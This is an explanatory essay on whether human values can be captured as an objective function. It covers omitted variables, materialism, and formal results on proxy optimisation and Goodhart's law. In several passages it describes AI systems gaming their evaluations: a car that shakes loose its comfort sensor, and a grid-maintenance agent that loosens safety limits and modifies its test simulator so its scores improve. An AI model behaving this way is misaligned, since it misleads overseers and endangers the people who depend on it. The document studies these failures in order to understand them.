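# Can human values be written as an objective function? Omitted variables and the assumption of materialism

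## What does it mean to say that a value function leaves something out?

Many AI systems work by optimisation. A designer picks a function that gives each possible outcome a number, and the system searches for behaviour that makes the number as high as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the "standard model" of AI. Other fields work the same way. Control theorists minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise an expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups.

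A system that acts on people's behalf needs a function that reflects what they care about. Critics give two reasons to doubt that it can have one. Some hold that any function people manage to write down will leave out things they care about, which a powerful optimiser will then ruin. Others object more fundamentally that human values are not a function of this kind at all, and that anyone who treats them as one has already assumed materialism, the view that everything is physical. Both objections depend on what a value function is, and the phrase has more than one meaning.

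### Objectives, rewards and value functions

Suppose a passenger asks a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible. An engineer who takes the request literally could design the car to maximise the negative of the trip time in minutes. A 31-minute trip then scores −31, and a 19-minute trip scores higher, at −19. This function is the car's **objective**, the function that designers build or train a system to maximise. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction by the Future of Life Institute, describes the passenger of such a car arriving "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit".

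The passenger would have scored that trip differently. A **value function**, in the everyday sense, is a rule that takes a description of the world and gives a number for how good that world is. The passenger's value function would presumably score a calm 31-minute trip much higher than a terrifying 19-minute one.

We can describe a trip as a list of **variables**, aspects of the world that can take different values: x₁ for the minutes it takes, x₂ for the number of people hurt, x₃ for the hardest braking, x₄ for the number of red lights the car runs, and so on up to xₙ. The engineer's objective, U(x) = −x₁, does not depend on x₂, because changing x₂ alone never changes U. An **omitted variable** is one that people care about but the objective does not depend on. The number of people hurt is an omitted variable here, but the colour of the lorry in the next lane is not, because nobody cares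 about it.

A system can still track a variable that its objective omits. The airport car will keep its battery charged, because a flat battery would delay arrival, and for the same reason it will avoid a crash that would stop it on the way. But it has no reason to protect the passenger from an injury that doesn't delay the trip.

A variable can also be left out before anyone writes a formula, through the choice of **domain**, the set of things to which a function assigns numbers. The engineer might score only end states, such as "at the terminal at 9:40", or whole trips. If the domain is end states, a trip on which the car ran six red lights and hit nothing must get the same number as a careful trip that ended at the same time. No choice of weights can fix this, because the description of an end state doesn't include the red lights.

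Engineers seldom score a whole trip in one go. In reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by trial and error, they use a **reward function**, which gives a number for each step, and they add the numbers up. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the total for a trip τ as

G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where s stands for the state of the car and its surroundings, a for the car's action, and t for the time step. A reward of −1 per minute adds up to −31 over a 31-minute trip. Since traffic varies, the same way of driving produces different totals on different days, and the training aims at the highest average total.

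In reinforcement learning, "value function" has a technical meaning that causes much confusion. It means the total reward a system can expect from a given state onwards if it keeps acting in a given way. Suppose a car is 12 minutes from the airport on a clear road, with an even chance of a jam that adds 10 minutes. If each minute carries a reward of −1, the car's value is −17. This number is a forecast of the total reward, and it doesn't show whether that reward was a good one to aim at. If the reward omits injuries, the forecast omits them too. A clearer name for it is **expected return**, which leaves "value function" free for the everyday sense.

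Nobody trains real self-driving cars on travel time alone. Knox and colleagues list what a full measure of driving would have to cover: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on everyone outside the car, including pollution and effects on the climate. Published rewards cover part of this list. In *CaRL* (2025), the reward at each step is the share of the route completed in that step, multiplied by penalty factors, minus 1 if the car collides or runs a red light. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A stretch with a collision scores −5. Any other stretch is scored by progress along the route, scaled down for poor lane position, unsuitable speed, closeness to a collision or discomfort. The comfort factor never falls below 0.5, so even the roughest ride loses at most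 half of the reward for progress. Neither reward includes fuel, wear or pollution.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the nearest real counterpart to the airport request, a driving system that switches between reward functions according to the passenger's command. In comfort mode, the reward puts less weight on speed and subtracts the square of the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

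Jerk is a **proxy**, a simpler or more measurable function that a system optimises in place of what people actually want. In formal models, what people actually want is called **true utility**, which by assumption captures everything the people in the model care about. Low jerk usually goes with a pleasant ride, but a ride can have low jerk and still be unpleasant, for example if the car stays a metre behind a lorry.

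Some omissions are deliberate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) advises designers to include only the attributes they need, because extra terms make a reward harder to tune and can conflict with one another during training. Following this reasonable engineering advice means leaving out things that somebody cares about.

### Russell's formulation and King Midas

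The best-known statement of what goes wrong is a comment Russell wrote in November 2014 on *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published on Edge.org. Lanier (2014) argued that the mythology around AI does the damage, not the algorithms. Russell disagreed, arguing that the danger lies in machines that are very good at making decisions, even if they are neither conscious nor malicious. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, reposted the comment as a description of its own position.

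Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

In the airport case k is 1. Suppose the car can save one second by braking harder at a junction. The saved second raises the score and the discomfort does not lower it, so the car brakes harder. The same reasoning applies at every junction and to every further increase in braking, until the car reaches a physical limit such as the grip of its tyres. A system that is indifferent to a variable will therefore give up any amount of it for the smallest gain elsewhere, rather than leave it alone.

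That reasoning holds only if the variables are linked. Comfort suffers because the car can save time by sacrificing it. Changing the radio station saves no time, so the car has no reason to do it. Russell allowed for this by writing "often" and "may", and researchers have since worked out formal conditions under which the damage occurs.

Russell compared the problem to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, and summarized it as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In the Greek myth, the god Dionysus grants Midas a wish, and Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. His bread and wine then turn to gold too, and he has to beg for release before he starves.

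Midas's objective depends only on the amount of gold and omits whether he can eat. To call his wish incomplete, we need to assume only that he prefers some outcome with less gold but edible bread. His preferences over everything need not form a single complete function. It is easy to read the story as if Midas had such a function in mind and his wish were a bad copy of it. That reading assumes more than the myth contains, and the deeper objection is to that reading.

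### Materialism and supervenience

**Materialism** is the thesis that everything is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) treats "materialism" and "physicalism" as names for the same view, as many philosophers now do. Materialists accept that the world contains moods, promises and institutions, but hold that these are ultimately physical, or at least stand in the right relation to what is physical. For example, no physical object seems to be identical with a United States federal appeals court, yet a materialist can say that the court exists and has its powers because of physical facts about people, buildings and documents.

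Philosophers most often use **supervenience** to make this precise. One kind of fact supervenes on another when the first cannot differ without some difference in the second. The encyclopedia borrows the philosopher David Lewis's example of a picture made of dots on a grid. Two such pictures with the same dots in the same places cannot differ in how symmetrical or cluttered they are. If everything supervenes on the physical, any world physically identical to ours also matches it in its minds, its courts and whatever is good or bad in it.

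A mathematical function gives one output for each input. If a world's goodness supervenes on its physical facts, two physically identical worlds cannot differ in goodness, so there is a function from complete physical descriptions to degrees of goodness. Its existence does not imply that anyone could write it down.

### Representation, specification and reduction

When people say that human values are, or are not, a function, they may be making any of three claims.

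**Representation** is the claim that a function matching a person's values exists. Suppose the airport passenger can compare any two trips, and the comparisons never run in a circle. If there are five possible trips, we can give the passenger's favourite the number 5, the next 4, and so on down to 1. The better trip always has the higher number, so the function exists, even if nobody ever thinks of it. The numbers 100, 60, 9, 2 and 0 would work equally well, since so far only the order matters.

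Risk gives the sizes of the numbers a meaning. Take three outcomes that Knox and colleagues use: the car crashes halfway, the car stays parked, the car arrives. Give the crash 0 and the arrival 1. Then offer the passenger a choice between staying parked for certain and a ride that arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes. At the value of p where the passenger has no preference, the two options must have the same average score:

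G(parked) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

A passenger who would accept at most one crash in a million rides gives the parked car a value of 0.999999. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved more generally that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions "can be viewed as having a utility function", as Russell's 2022 essay puts it. The agent need not consult the function or know that it exists.

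**Specification** is the claim that people can get hold of the function, either by stating it or by having a machine learn it. To **codify** a value function is to state it in a finite rule that someone could apply without already having the values. Specification can fail even when representation holds. Knox and colleagues examined ten published reward functions for driving, nine of which could be used to compare a trip that crashes halfway with leaving the car parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score, but the engineers who wrote them surely preferred a parked car to a wrecked one. None of the nine set a stricter safety standard than the researchers' rough estimate of how safely a drunk 16- or 17-year-old drives, although one was for a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply.

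Russell instead favours learning the function from behaviour, with the machine treating people's choices, commands and requests as evidence about what they want. But in the airport case, a machine could watch ten thousand ordinary trips without seeing any driver weigh a pedestrian's life against four minutes, and functions that assign very different values to that trade-off would fit the data equally well.

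**Reduction** is the claim that values are nothing over and above such a function of physical facts. It is much stronger than representation, and also stronger than supervenience, because one thing can depend completely on another and still have a nature of its own. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Kit Fine. The set whose only member is Socrates exists in every world where Socrates does, so facts about the set supervene on facts about the man, yet a set is a very different sort of thing from a man.

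Two passengers might rank every possible trip in the same order and take the same risks. One is a materialist, who thinks the badness of terrifying a pedestrian consists entirely in physical facts about nerves and behaviour. The other believes that the pedestrian has a soul, and that frightening people to save four minutes wrongs them in a way no physical description captures. The same function represents both passengers' preferences. The believer in souls can consistently grant that this function exists, doubt that any engineer or machine will ever recover it, and deny that it is what makes frightening the pedestrian wrong. A function can have anything in its domain, including trips described as "broke a promise" or "wronged a stranger", but the numbers it assigns don't specify what makes one trip better than another.

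The complaint about omitted variables is therefore about specification, and someone who makes it can fully accept representation. The charge of materialism applies most directly to reduction. To extend it to representation, a critic has to show that the mere existence of the function already commits us to the physical picture.

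## When does leaving out a variable make the outcome bad?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) work out mathematical conditions under which the damage Russell warned of is certain. They assume that a function representing people's values exists, and ask how much is lost when a machine is given only part of it.

### Variables that compete for a budget

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each variable that people care about. True utility U(s) rises whenever one variable goes up and the others stay the same.

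The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 expresses the scarcity of resources. Like U, C rises with every variable, because more of any good thing uses more resources. Each variable also has a lower bound bᵢ. For example, a forest cannot have fewer than zero trees.

The designer cannot list all L variables and gives the machine an objective that depends on only J of them. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth calls such an objective a **subset proxy**. The machine then changes the world in steps, each within the constraint, until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not specify which sequence of steps it takes.

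"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a service that recommends videos and posts. The designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximise ad revenue plus engagement quality.

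A service that starts with a chronological feed might have high diversity and well-being. Suppose the four levels start at 3, 3, 5 and 5, and that none can fall below zero. One possible route to the proxy's optimum looks like this:

| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Budget used up | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
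| Further on | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy's optimum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system uses spare attention, and nothing gets worse. True utility reaches 20, the highest value the budget allows. After that, every gain in revenue and engagement takes attention away from diversity and well-being. The last step lowers the omitted variables by 2 units and raises the measured ones by only 0.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated every pair of the four variables as a proxy, and each pair eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

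They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted variable is at its lower bound in that state, which explains the zeros in the last row. Suppose some omitted variable were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would not change the proxy, which doesn't depend on it, but would free a little of the budget. The machine could use this to raise the proxy by changing a variable that the proxy does depend on. So the state would not be the proxy's optimum, and the machine would not have stopped there.

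The proof assumes that C rises with every variable, meaning that everything people care about takes up resources the machine could use for something else. This is a strong assumption. The airport car loses no time by leaving the radio alone, and it saves time by keeping its battery charged. The theorem does not cover omitted variables like these, which may stay the same or even improve.

Even where the theorem applies, the final state need not be bad. If the designer of the recommender had included three of the four variables, the system would end with each of them at 5.77 and the fourth at zero. True utility would rise from 16 to 17.3. An argument that an omission does harm must therefore include a further premise about how much the omitted variables matter.

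### Losses without limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition called compactness. For a given level of utility u, the condition applies to the set of all states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u, ignoring the lower bounds. This set is compact if it includes its own edge and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.

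If this holds for every u, then no subset proxy is safe. However low we set u, the outcome will end up at or below it, provided that some omitted variable can fall far enough. Conversely, if compactness fails, there is at least one subset proxy for which harm is not guaranteed.

An example from Neth has only two variables, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and the constraint is

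2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

True utility is x + y. The best state has equal amounts of both, so 2ˣ = 10 and x = y ≈ 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. But beauty (y) is hard to measure, so the designer uses x alone as the proxy. The machine lowers y to zero, which still uses 2⁰ = 1 of the budget and leaves 19 for x. So x = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25, and because y is zero, true utility is also about 4.25.

Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. The state (3, 3) has a true utility of 6 and uses 16 of the 20 units. From there, the machine can first use the remaining 4 to increase happiness, which raises true utility to 6.58, but it then gives up beauty for more happiness and ends at 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), where true utility is only 4, the same end state is a small gain. Before reaching that end state, the machine may well pass through (4, 2), where true utility is 6.

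Now suppose beauty can fall below zero. Happiness can never exceed log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32, so the machine gains less than 0.08 units of happiness by pushing beauty below zero, however far it falls. If the lower bound on beauty is −1, the final state is worth 3.29, which is a loss even from the start at (2, 2). If the bound is −10, the final state is worth −5.7, and at −100 it is worth about −96.

This happens because each further unit of happiness takes more of the budget than the last. It also happens if people value each further unit less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two effects in a quantity they call sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of budget spent on a variable. In the third row of the recommender table, a little attention spent on well-being adds seven times as much utility as the same amount spent on ad revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if each variable's sensitivity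 shrinks towards zero as the variable grows, compactness follows under some further technical assumptions.

Without diminishing returns, a subset proxy can be harmless. Neth changes the constraint to x + y ≤ 5 and true utility to x + 2y, and lets the machine maximise y. Giving up one unit of x allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much utility as the lost x did, so the lower x can fall, the better the outcome. If the designer had picked x as the proxy instead, the harm would be unlimited. When compactness fails, it therefore matters a great deal which variables the designer leaves out.

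### Neth's balance conditions

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. The first is that it is too weak to establish that anyone loses. The example that starts at (2, 2) satisfies compactness, yet the world ends up slightly better than it began. The theorem guarantees harm only if some omitted variable can fall far enough, which may not be possible.

Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out every utility function that has a floor. Suppose that no state can be worth less than 0. Then all states are worth at least 0, and the set that should be compact contains every state within the budget, including states where some variable is arbitrarily low. That set stretches to infinity. But a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with

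1 / (1 + e^−(x+y)),

which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order as before. Compactness now fails. Yet the machine still moves the world from (3, 3) to the same worse state, and true utility drops from 0.998 to 0.986.

Neth offers two replacements. The first, *Minimal Balance*, holds if at least one omitted variable is above its minimum in every feasible state with the highest true utility. The machine drives all omitted variables to their minimum, so if this condition holds, it cannot reach any of those states. This conclusion is modest because people may still end up better off than they were.

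*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted variable starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that variable at its minimum is worse than the status quo. In the two-variable example, the best state without any beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for the start at (3, 3) but not for the one at (2, 2). Neth also gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might benefit from publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant. But if papers with no significance would leave its research worse than it is today, however many it published, Actual Balance holds and maximising publications will eventually do harm.

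Once we know that omitted variables go to their minimum, Actual Balance almost immediately implies that the outcome is bad. Actual Balance may well be false for a machine with limited reach, which may be unable to reduce anything very important to its minimum. But it is hard to deny for a machine that can reshape the whole planet, because almost nobody would swap the present for a world without breathable air, whatever else that world contained.

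Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary, because several omissions can do harm together even if people could make up for any one of them. The recommender in the table doesn't satisfy Actual Balance. A service with either no diversity or no well-being, but 5.77 of everything else, would be worth 17.3, more than the initial 16. But the proxy omits both variables, and losing both brings the total down to 14.14.

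The balance conditions also require less of the value function than compactness does. Compactness depends on the sizes of the numbers the function assigns, and is preserved only under changes of zero point and unit. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, which may leave some pairs of states unranked, and Minimal Balance needs only a set of best states. Someone who doubts that human values amount to a precise numerical function can therefore still accept Neth's argument.

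None of these results establishes when the damage would happen. They describe where the machine ends up, and true utility may rise for a long time before it falls. Neth notes that outside events, or the machine's lack of control over the world, could also stop the machine from ever reaching the minimum.

### Proxies that merely go along with the goal

Some proxies contain nothing that people value for its own sake. A step count, for example, is useful because people who walk more tend to be healthier. According to Neth, the theorem about minimums covers these proxies too, since its proof only requires the proxy to rise with the variables it depends on. If steps and health compete for the same resources, a machine that maximises steps will drive health to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated beforehand.

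Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, especially on how often very large discrepancies occur. Suppose an official looks for the best of 100,000 schools by picking the one with the highest test scores. The winner is probably a good school if scores are never far off, but if a handful of schools inflate their scores enormously, the winner is probably one of those.

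El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to discrepancies between measure and goal that depend on the goal. It also adds a benign form, in which the correlation between measure and goal vanishes at the extremes but the goal keeps improving. A vanishing correlation is therefore not enough to show that optimising a measure does harm.

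### Moderate targets and mixed motives

So far the machine has always maximised without limit. A designer might hope to avoid trouble by asking for a moderate amount instead. Suppose the airport passenger wants a trip of exactly 30 minutes, and the engineer uses the objective −(T − 30)², where T is the trip time in minutes. A calm drive may well take 30 minutes on average. But traffic makes T uncertain, and the average score is

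E[−(T − 30)²] = −(E[T] − 30)² − Var(T).

E[T] is the average trip time, and the variance Var(T) measures how widely trip times vary around it. Once the average matches the target, the first term is zero, and the car can raise its score only by reducing the variance. A standard deviation of 5 minutes gives a score of −25, and a standard deviation of 1 minute gives −1. To get even closer to zero, the car would need unusual control over its surroundings. It could race to the airport and wait round the corner until the half hour is up, or, if it were powerful enough, keep everyone else off the road. Although the target trip time is moderate, the objective still rewards making the variance extremely small.

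Accepting a range of times would partly help. If every trip between 25 and 35 minutes gets full marks, the car still maximises its chance of landing in that range, and it can always try to raise that chance from 99% to 99.9%. The damage depends on what the car can do. An ordinary car would run out of ways to improve its chances long before it could clear the roads.

Omitted variables do better when the proxy only partly determines the machine's behaviour. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model of workers who neglect the tasks that their employer doesn't measure. In their version, an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, giving weight λ to its evaluation and 1 − λ to its designer's true goals. They prove that the aspects outside the evaluation never get more effort than the designer would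 choose and usually get less, though not necessarily the minimum.

For example, suppose a system divides 100 units of effort between two equally important aspects, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort it gets. An even split is best and gives a total quality of 14.1. Now suppose the evaluation covers only one aspect, at its proper weight. If λ is 0.5, the system splits its effort 80 to 20, and total quality falls only to 13.4. If λ is 0.9, the unmeasured aspect gets about 1 unit of effort, and total quality falls to 10.9. The unmeasured aspect gets nothing only when λ is 1, which is the case of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine, connected to people's goals only through the proxy.

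### Would it be enough to name every variable?

Subset proxies fail because something is missing, but a list that included everything might be very long. Wang and Huang consider AI systems that use tools, such as a search engine or a program that sends emails, and assume that a fixed share of all pairs of tools can interact in ways that need separate checks. There are 45 pairs among 10 tools and 4,950 among 100. If the number of checks the designer can make grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the checks will cover a shrinking fraction of what matters.

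*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that even completing the list would not rule out disaster. In the paper's models, researchers train an agent until its value function passes some test of similarity to the human one. The agent then optimises the world with growing power. Cross and colleagues call the agent's function catastrophic if this brings the average value for humans to its lowest possible level, whatever the method of optimisation.

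Their simplest example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. The agent decides whether each train goes straight (a) or turns (b). If both turn, they crash. The humans and the agent value the four possible states as follows:

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight (aa) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns (ab) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns (ba) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
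| Both turn and crash (bb) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's values match the human ones in three of the four states, and its description of the world omits nothing. But the one mistake makes the crash the state it ranks highest, so it crashes the trains.

Cross and colleagues prove that when the humans regard no state as perfect, a single wrong state can always be enough to cause a catastrophe. A test that rules out catastrophe must then allow no errors. With 10 switches there are 1,024 states to get right, and with 30 there are about a billion.

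If the humans give some states the top score of 1, a catastrophic function has to get all of those states wrong, because otherwise one of them would also be among the states the agent scores highest. If the humans use at least three different scores, the function must also get at least one other state wrong. With 100 top-scoring states out of 1,024, that means at least 101 errors, covering nearly a tenth of all states. It is therefore much easier to serve people safely when many different outcomes would fully satisfy them.

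The second model has infinitely many states, each described by n numbers between 0 and 1. The human value function f and the agent's function g are both continuous, with values from 0 to 1. The researchers test g on randomly drawn states, and it passes if it rarely differs from f by more than a small tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic g always passes, however small the tolerance and however rare the differences must be, as long as the states are drawn from a continuous distribution.

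To construct such a g, they take the human function f and find a state b where f is 0, the worst possible value. They trim f slightly so that it never quite reaches 0 or 1. Then they add a thin spike up to exactly 1 at b and another down to 0 at some other state, so that g still covers the whole range. They can make the spikes so thin that the test almost never hits them. But a powerful optimiser looks for the highest point of g, which is the tip of the spike at b, where f is 0.

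In a world described by many numbers, even a fairly wide spike is easy to miss. With ten numbers, a spike with a radius of 0.01 takes up about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ of the space. A trillion random checks would almost certainly miss it.

The result depends on what the test leaves unchecked. If g were within ε of f in every state, with no exceptions, the agent could do little harm. Let x_g be the state that the agent likes best and x_f the state that humans like best. Then

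f(x_g) ≥ g(x_g) − ε ≥ g(x_f) − ε ≥ f(x_f) − 2ε,

so the humans lose at most 2ε. An objective can be slightly wrong everywhere without causing a disaster. It causes one when it is badly wrong somewhere and the optimiser goes there.

The spike also has to be steep. If neither function could change faster than some known rate, any disagreement as large as the one at b would extend over a region of some minimum size, and we would find it with enough random checks. In a world with many dimensions, though, the number of checks needed could be impossibly large.

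The third model comes closest to the idea of naming every variable. The agent's function rises with each variable the humans care about and depends on nothing else, but it may weigh those variables differently than the humans do. Cross and colleagues call this a **tradeoff proxy**. Suppose that human value is 2a + b and the agent maximises a + 2b. If a and b cannot be negative and must add up to at most 10, the humans would choose 10 units of a, worth 20 to them, but the agent chooses 10 units of b, worth only 10. If the squares of a and b must add up to at most 100 instead, the agent chooses a mixture worth 17.9 to the humans out of a possible 22.4, so the same wrong weights lose a fifth of the value rather than half.

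The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no variable can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues find that, in worlds where every variable has an upper and a lower limit, each state on this frontier has a tradeoff proxy that leads the agent to exactly that state. A tradeoff proxy therefore does the most harm when it leads the agent to the frontier state that humans like least.

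They illustrate this with an agent that runs a restaurant. Its goals are to serve many meals and to satisfy customers, and it has accurate data on both. With a fixed budget, it can serve a few excellent meals or many poor ones. At one end of this tradeoff, it serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero. This outcome can still score highest under an objective that always increases with satisfaction when the number of meals is the same.

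Naming every variable gives some protection, because the agent always ends up on the frontier. It will never, for example, waste the ingredients and serve nobody. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst state of all only if some state is neither better on every variable nor worse on every variable than any other state. Cross and colleagues say that such worlds are possible but not very natural.

All these theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the function with the spikes "not particularly natural". The usual argument that human values are fragile makes a stronger claim. The blog post *but exactly how complex and fragile* summarises it as saying that if we get our description of a good future even slightly wrong, "most futures that fit our description will be worthless". To support "most",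 we would need to know how probable each proxy is. Machine-learning systems seem to favour simple functions, which might make thin spikes rare. But Cross and colleagues point out that what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the functions, so we cannot yet put numbers on these probabilities. A tradeoff proxy with the wrong weights needs no strange construction, and seems the more realistic worry.

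### Capability and catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much information a designer would have to give a machine to make it safe. They consider objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the machine brings them about, and call these consequentialist.

Under the paper's definition, an outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set somewhere between the results of two robots, each ignorant in a different way. The first is a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which would probably fall over and lie on the floor, useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images. It would do everything in its power to obtain the right images, and might leave nothing of the world as we know it. By this standard, a robot that knows nothing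 is fairly safe, and the danger comes from pursuing the wrong objective with great skill.

One example is an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes tests in a simulator, but it omits the risk of a massive blackout. Only a highly capable agent could exploit this omission, because one that acts at random will get hardly any code changes accepted. Most power cuts happen because the grid protects itself by shutting down a section when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable agent can reduce the number of power cuts by loosening these limits, and it can pass the tests by changing the simulator. Both scores then improve while the risk of a massive blackout grows.

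Marklund and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about true utility if a fully capable machine is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable machine could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is small, the designer can't just describe one good outcome, because it will probably be out of reach, and has to describe a long list of alternatives. D depends on the safety threshold V and on a baseline q, which is slightly above the value of optimising an unrelated objective:

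D = V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)).

D grows as q shrinks towards zero, or roughly speaking as good outcomes become rarer.

For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula can give much smaller numbers. If V is 0.5 and q is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a billion, the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which fits on a phone. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if good outcomes are vastly rarer than this or any particular outcome is much harder to bring about, and nobody has measured either quantity.

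The proof also assumes that the machine can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. In reality, someone who learns that people dislike blackouts learns something about an enormous number of possible futures. Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes form groups and the machine can generalise perfectly within each group. They argue that the bound could remain just as large. But the machine still learns nothing about one group from another, so the theorem leaves out the broad rules that people use to judge outcomes. Both theorems also assume that what people value is independent of which outcomes the machine can bring about.

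Their last result concerns weaker machines. They keep the machine close to the harmless behaviour of an ignorant one, and let it move away only to the extent that the proxy rewards doing so. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about true utility is enough for some proxy to do better than ignorance, if the machine optimises it gently enough. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". A proxy that would lead to catastrophe if fully optimised can be useful to a less capable machine, much as the recommender improves on its starting point before it does damage.

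It is less clear how far these results apply to existing AI. Marklund and colleagues write that the results cover any objective that current industrial methods produce, but they acknowledge that companies usually stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer changes. Such a system does not explicitly maximise its objective while in use, and they leave the question of when it would behave as if it did to future work.

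## What do real systems show about missing variables?

Real systems optimise far less thoroughly than the machines in these proofs, and researchers cannot look up people's true utility to see how much a system has reduced it. When a system behaves badly, its designers have often forgotten a variable, but an objective can also fail in other ways that need different repairs.

### Omission, mismeasurement and gaming

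If the airport car's reward counts only minutes, the car brakes as hard as its tyres allow. This fault is **omission**, because nothing in the reward depends on comfort. Suppose the engineer then adds a penalty for jerk, but fixes the sensor to a rubber mount that absorbs half of every jolt. The reward now depends on comfort but measures it inaccurately, which is **mismeasurement**. Now suppose the car learns by trial and error that a certain pothole shakes the sensor's plug loose, after which the sensor reads zero. It then drives over that pothole at the start of every trip, which raises its score but leaves the ride as rough as before. This is **gaming** the grader, which is the device, program or person that produces the score.

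Researchers use "reward hacking" for omission, mismeasurement and gaming, which makes them easy to confuse. Omission and mismeasurement are faults in an objective, whereas gaming is behaviour that exploits such a fault. A more accurate sensor does not help if a car's reward has no term for comfort, and adding a term for cabin noise does not help if the car has learned to disable sensors.

### Ranking posts by engagement

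Social media is the usual example of a missing variable. Platforms predict how each user will engage with a post, and put the posts with the most predicted engagement at the top. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. These behaviours don't directly measure whether people are glad to have seen a tweet.

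In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users went through both sets in random order and reported what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

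The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site, so for politics, at least, engagement was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

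These effects are modest. In the formal model of proxy failure, every omitted variable ends at its minimum, but here the omitted variable rose a little on average, presumably because people often engage with tweets they like. Whether the fault was omission is also debatable. The company's objective omitted users' wishes if the company wanted time on the site for its own sake, but if it treated a reply as evidence that someone wanted the tweet, it included those wishes and measured them badly, since people also reply to things that infuriate them.

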